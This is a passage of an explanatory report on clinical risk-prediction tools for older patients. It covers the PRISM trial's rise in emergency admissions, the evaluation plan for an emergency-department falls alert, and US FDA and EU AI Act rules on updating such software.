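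The trial's 230,099 patients had a mean age of 41, but the 5% at highest risk had a mean age of about 70. The Welsh NHS was also paying practices to review high-risk patients, and practices in the trial did not have to start the reviews until they had the software, so the trial tested the tool and the payment together. Staff logged in only about eight times per practice, and most practices printed lists of patients, mainly to meet the payment rules.

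After adjustment, patients had 0.005 more emergency admissions a year with PRISM, an increase of about 3% on a base of 0.16. NIHR's *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions* gives the same percentage, while the trial paper's figure of 1% comes from an analysis on a logarithmic scale. Time in hospital also increased and NHS costs rose by £76 per patient per year, but mortality did not change.

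The paper reports that admissions rose most among the patients at highest risk. This is true of the two highest-risk groups on the logarithmic scale, but in ordinary counts their adjusted admissions were slightly lower with PRISM, by 0.035 and 0.063 per patient per year. The logarithmic scale gives less weight to people with many admissions, so perhaps more patients went into hospital at least once while fewer went repeatedly. NIHR's figures are consistent with more patients being admitted at least once. In the highest-risk group, 55.4% of patients had an emergency admission with PRISM, compared with 44.7% without it.

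The researchers also report better physical health with PRISM, based on questionnaires with a 45% response rate. This result is unreliable because, according to the paper's scores, the lowest-risk patients, with a mean age of 37, had the worst physical health. The scale may have been reversed.

The extra admissions most likely happened because GPs noticed more problems but had few ways to deal with them outside hospital. The researchers suggest that PRISM and the payments alerted GPs to unmet needs and made them more willing to admit patients. A plan to give practices more access to community health teams was never carried out. PRISM's AUC of 0.75 was similar to that of other such tools, so a more accurate update would probably not have prevented the extra admissions. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* cites a review of 36 studies in which case management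 for vulnerable patients made no significant difference to mortality, costs or use of care.

When an emergency doctor is about to discharge a patient aged 65 or over with a high risk of falling, the Wisconsin falls tool displays an alert suggesting a referral to a falls clinic. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Hekman, Cochran and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for evaluating the tool at three hospitals. The researchers will compare patients just above the risk threshold for an alert with patients just below it, who should be very similar apart from the alert. This design, called regression discontinuity, avoids withholding alerts at random, but it measures the effect only for patients near the threshold.

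By April 2023, the tool had flagged 1,326 visits, doctors had referred 339 patients, and 45 of those patients had booked an appointment. That is 13% of those referred (the abstract reports 15%) and about 3% of the visits flagged. In earlier work cited in the protocol, referral to falls prevention cut the risk of a fall by 38%. If only the patients who booked got that benefit, falls after flagged visits would drop by little more than 1%, which the study would be very unlikely to detect. More patients may have booked later.

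The study has not yet shown whether the tool prevents falls. CenterWatch's *Effectiveness of an Automated Falls-Risk Screening and Referral Tool* still listed it as recruiting on 13 February 2026. The clinic's benefit is also uncertain. *Keeping Patients on Their Feet* describes mixed results from earlier trials of programmes that tackle several causes of falls. *Emergency department revisits and hospital readmissions following a fall-related emergency department presentation* finds little robust evidence that starting prevention in emergency departments reduces return visits.

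### What regulators require of updates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer would normally need new authorisation for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let manufacturers seek approval for planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan should contain:

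- a description of the intended changes, such as yearly retraining with the same inputs
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results an update must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The plan can't be used to give the software a fundamentally different purpose.

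Many risk scores for older patients may never go through this process, because the same Act excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers administrative software, including software that manages population health or predicts future use of care from past insurance claims. A score that an insurer uses to choose people for care management could fall under this exclusion.

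Another exclusion covers decision support for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A model whose reasoning clinicians cannot examine would probably not qualify. The FDA's 2022 guidance also treated software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as a device. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance to be more permissive about software that offers a single recommendation. If a score falls outside device regulation, the FDA does not check its updates, so patients depend on the testing that the developer and hospital choose to do.

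Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures to address any such loops. Like the Act's logging rules, this duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

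The wording most clearly fits a model that adjusts itself while in use. It less clearly covers a model that stays fixed for a year until its developers release a retrained version, although the same errors can pass from one version to the next through the training data. Article 43(4) resembles the American plans in that changes to a learning system do not require a new assessment if developers specified them in the original one.
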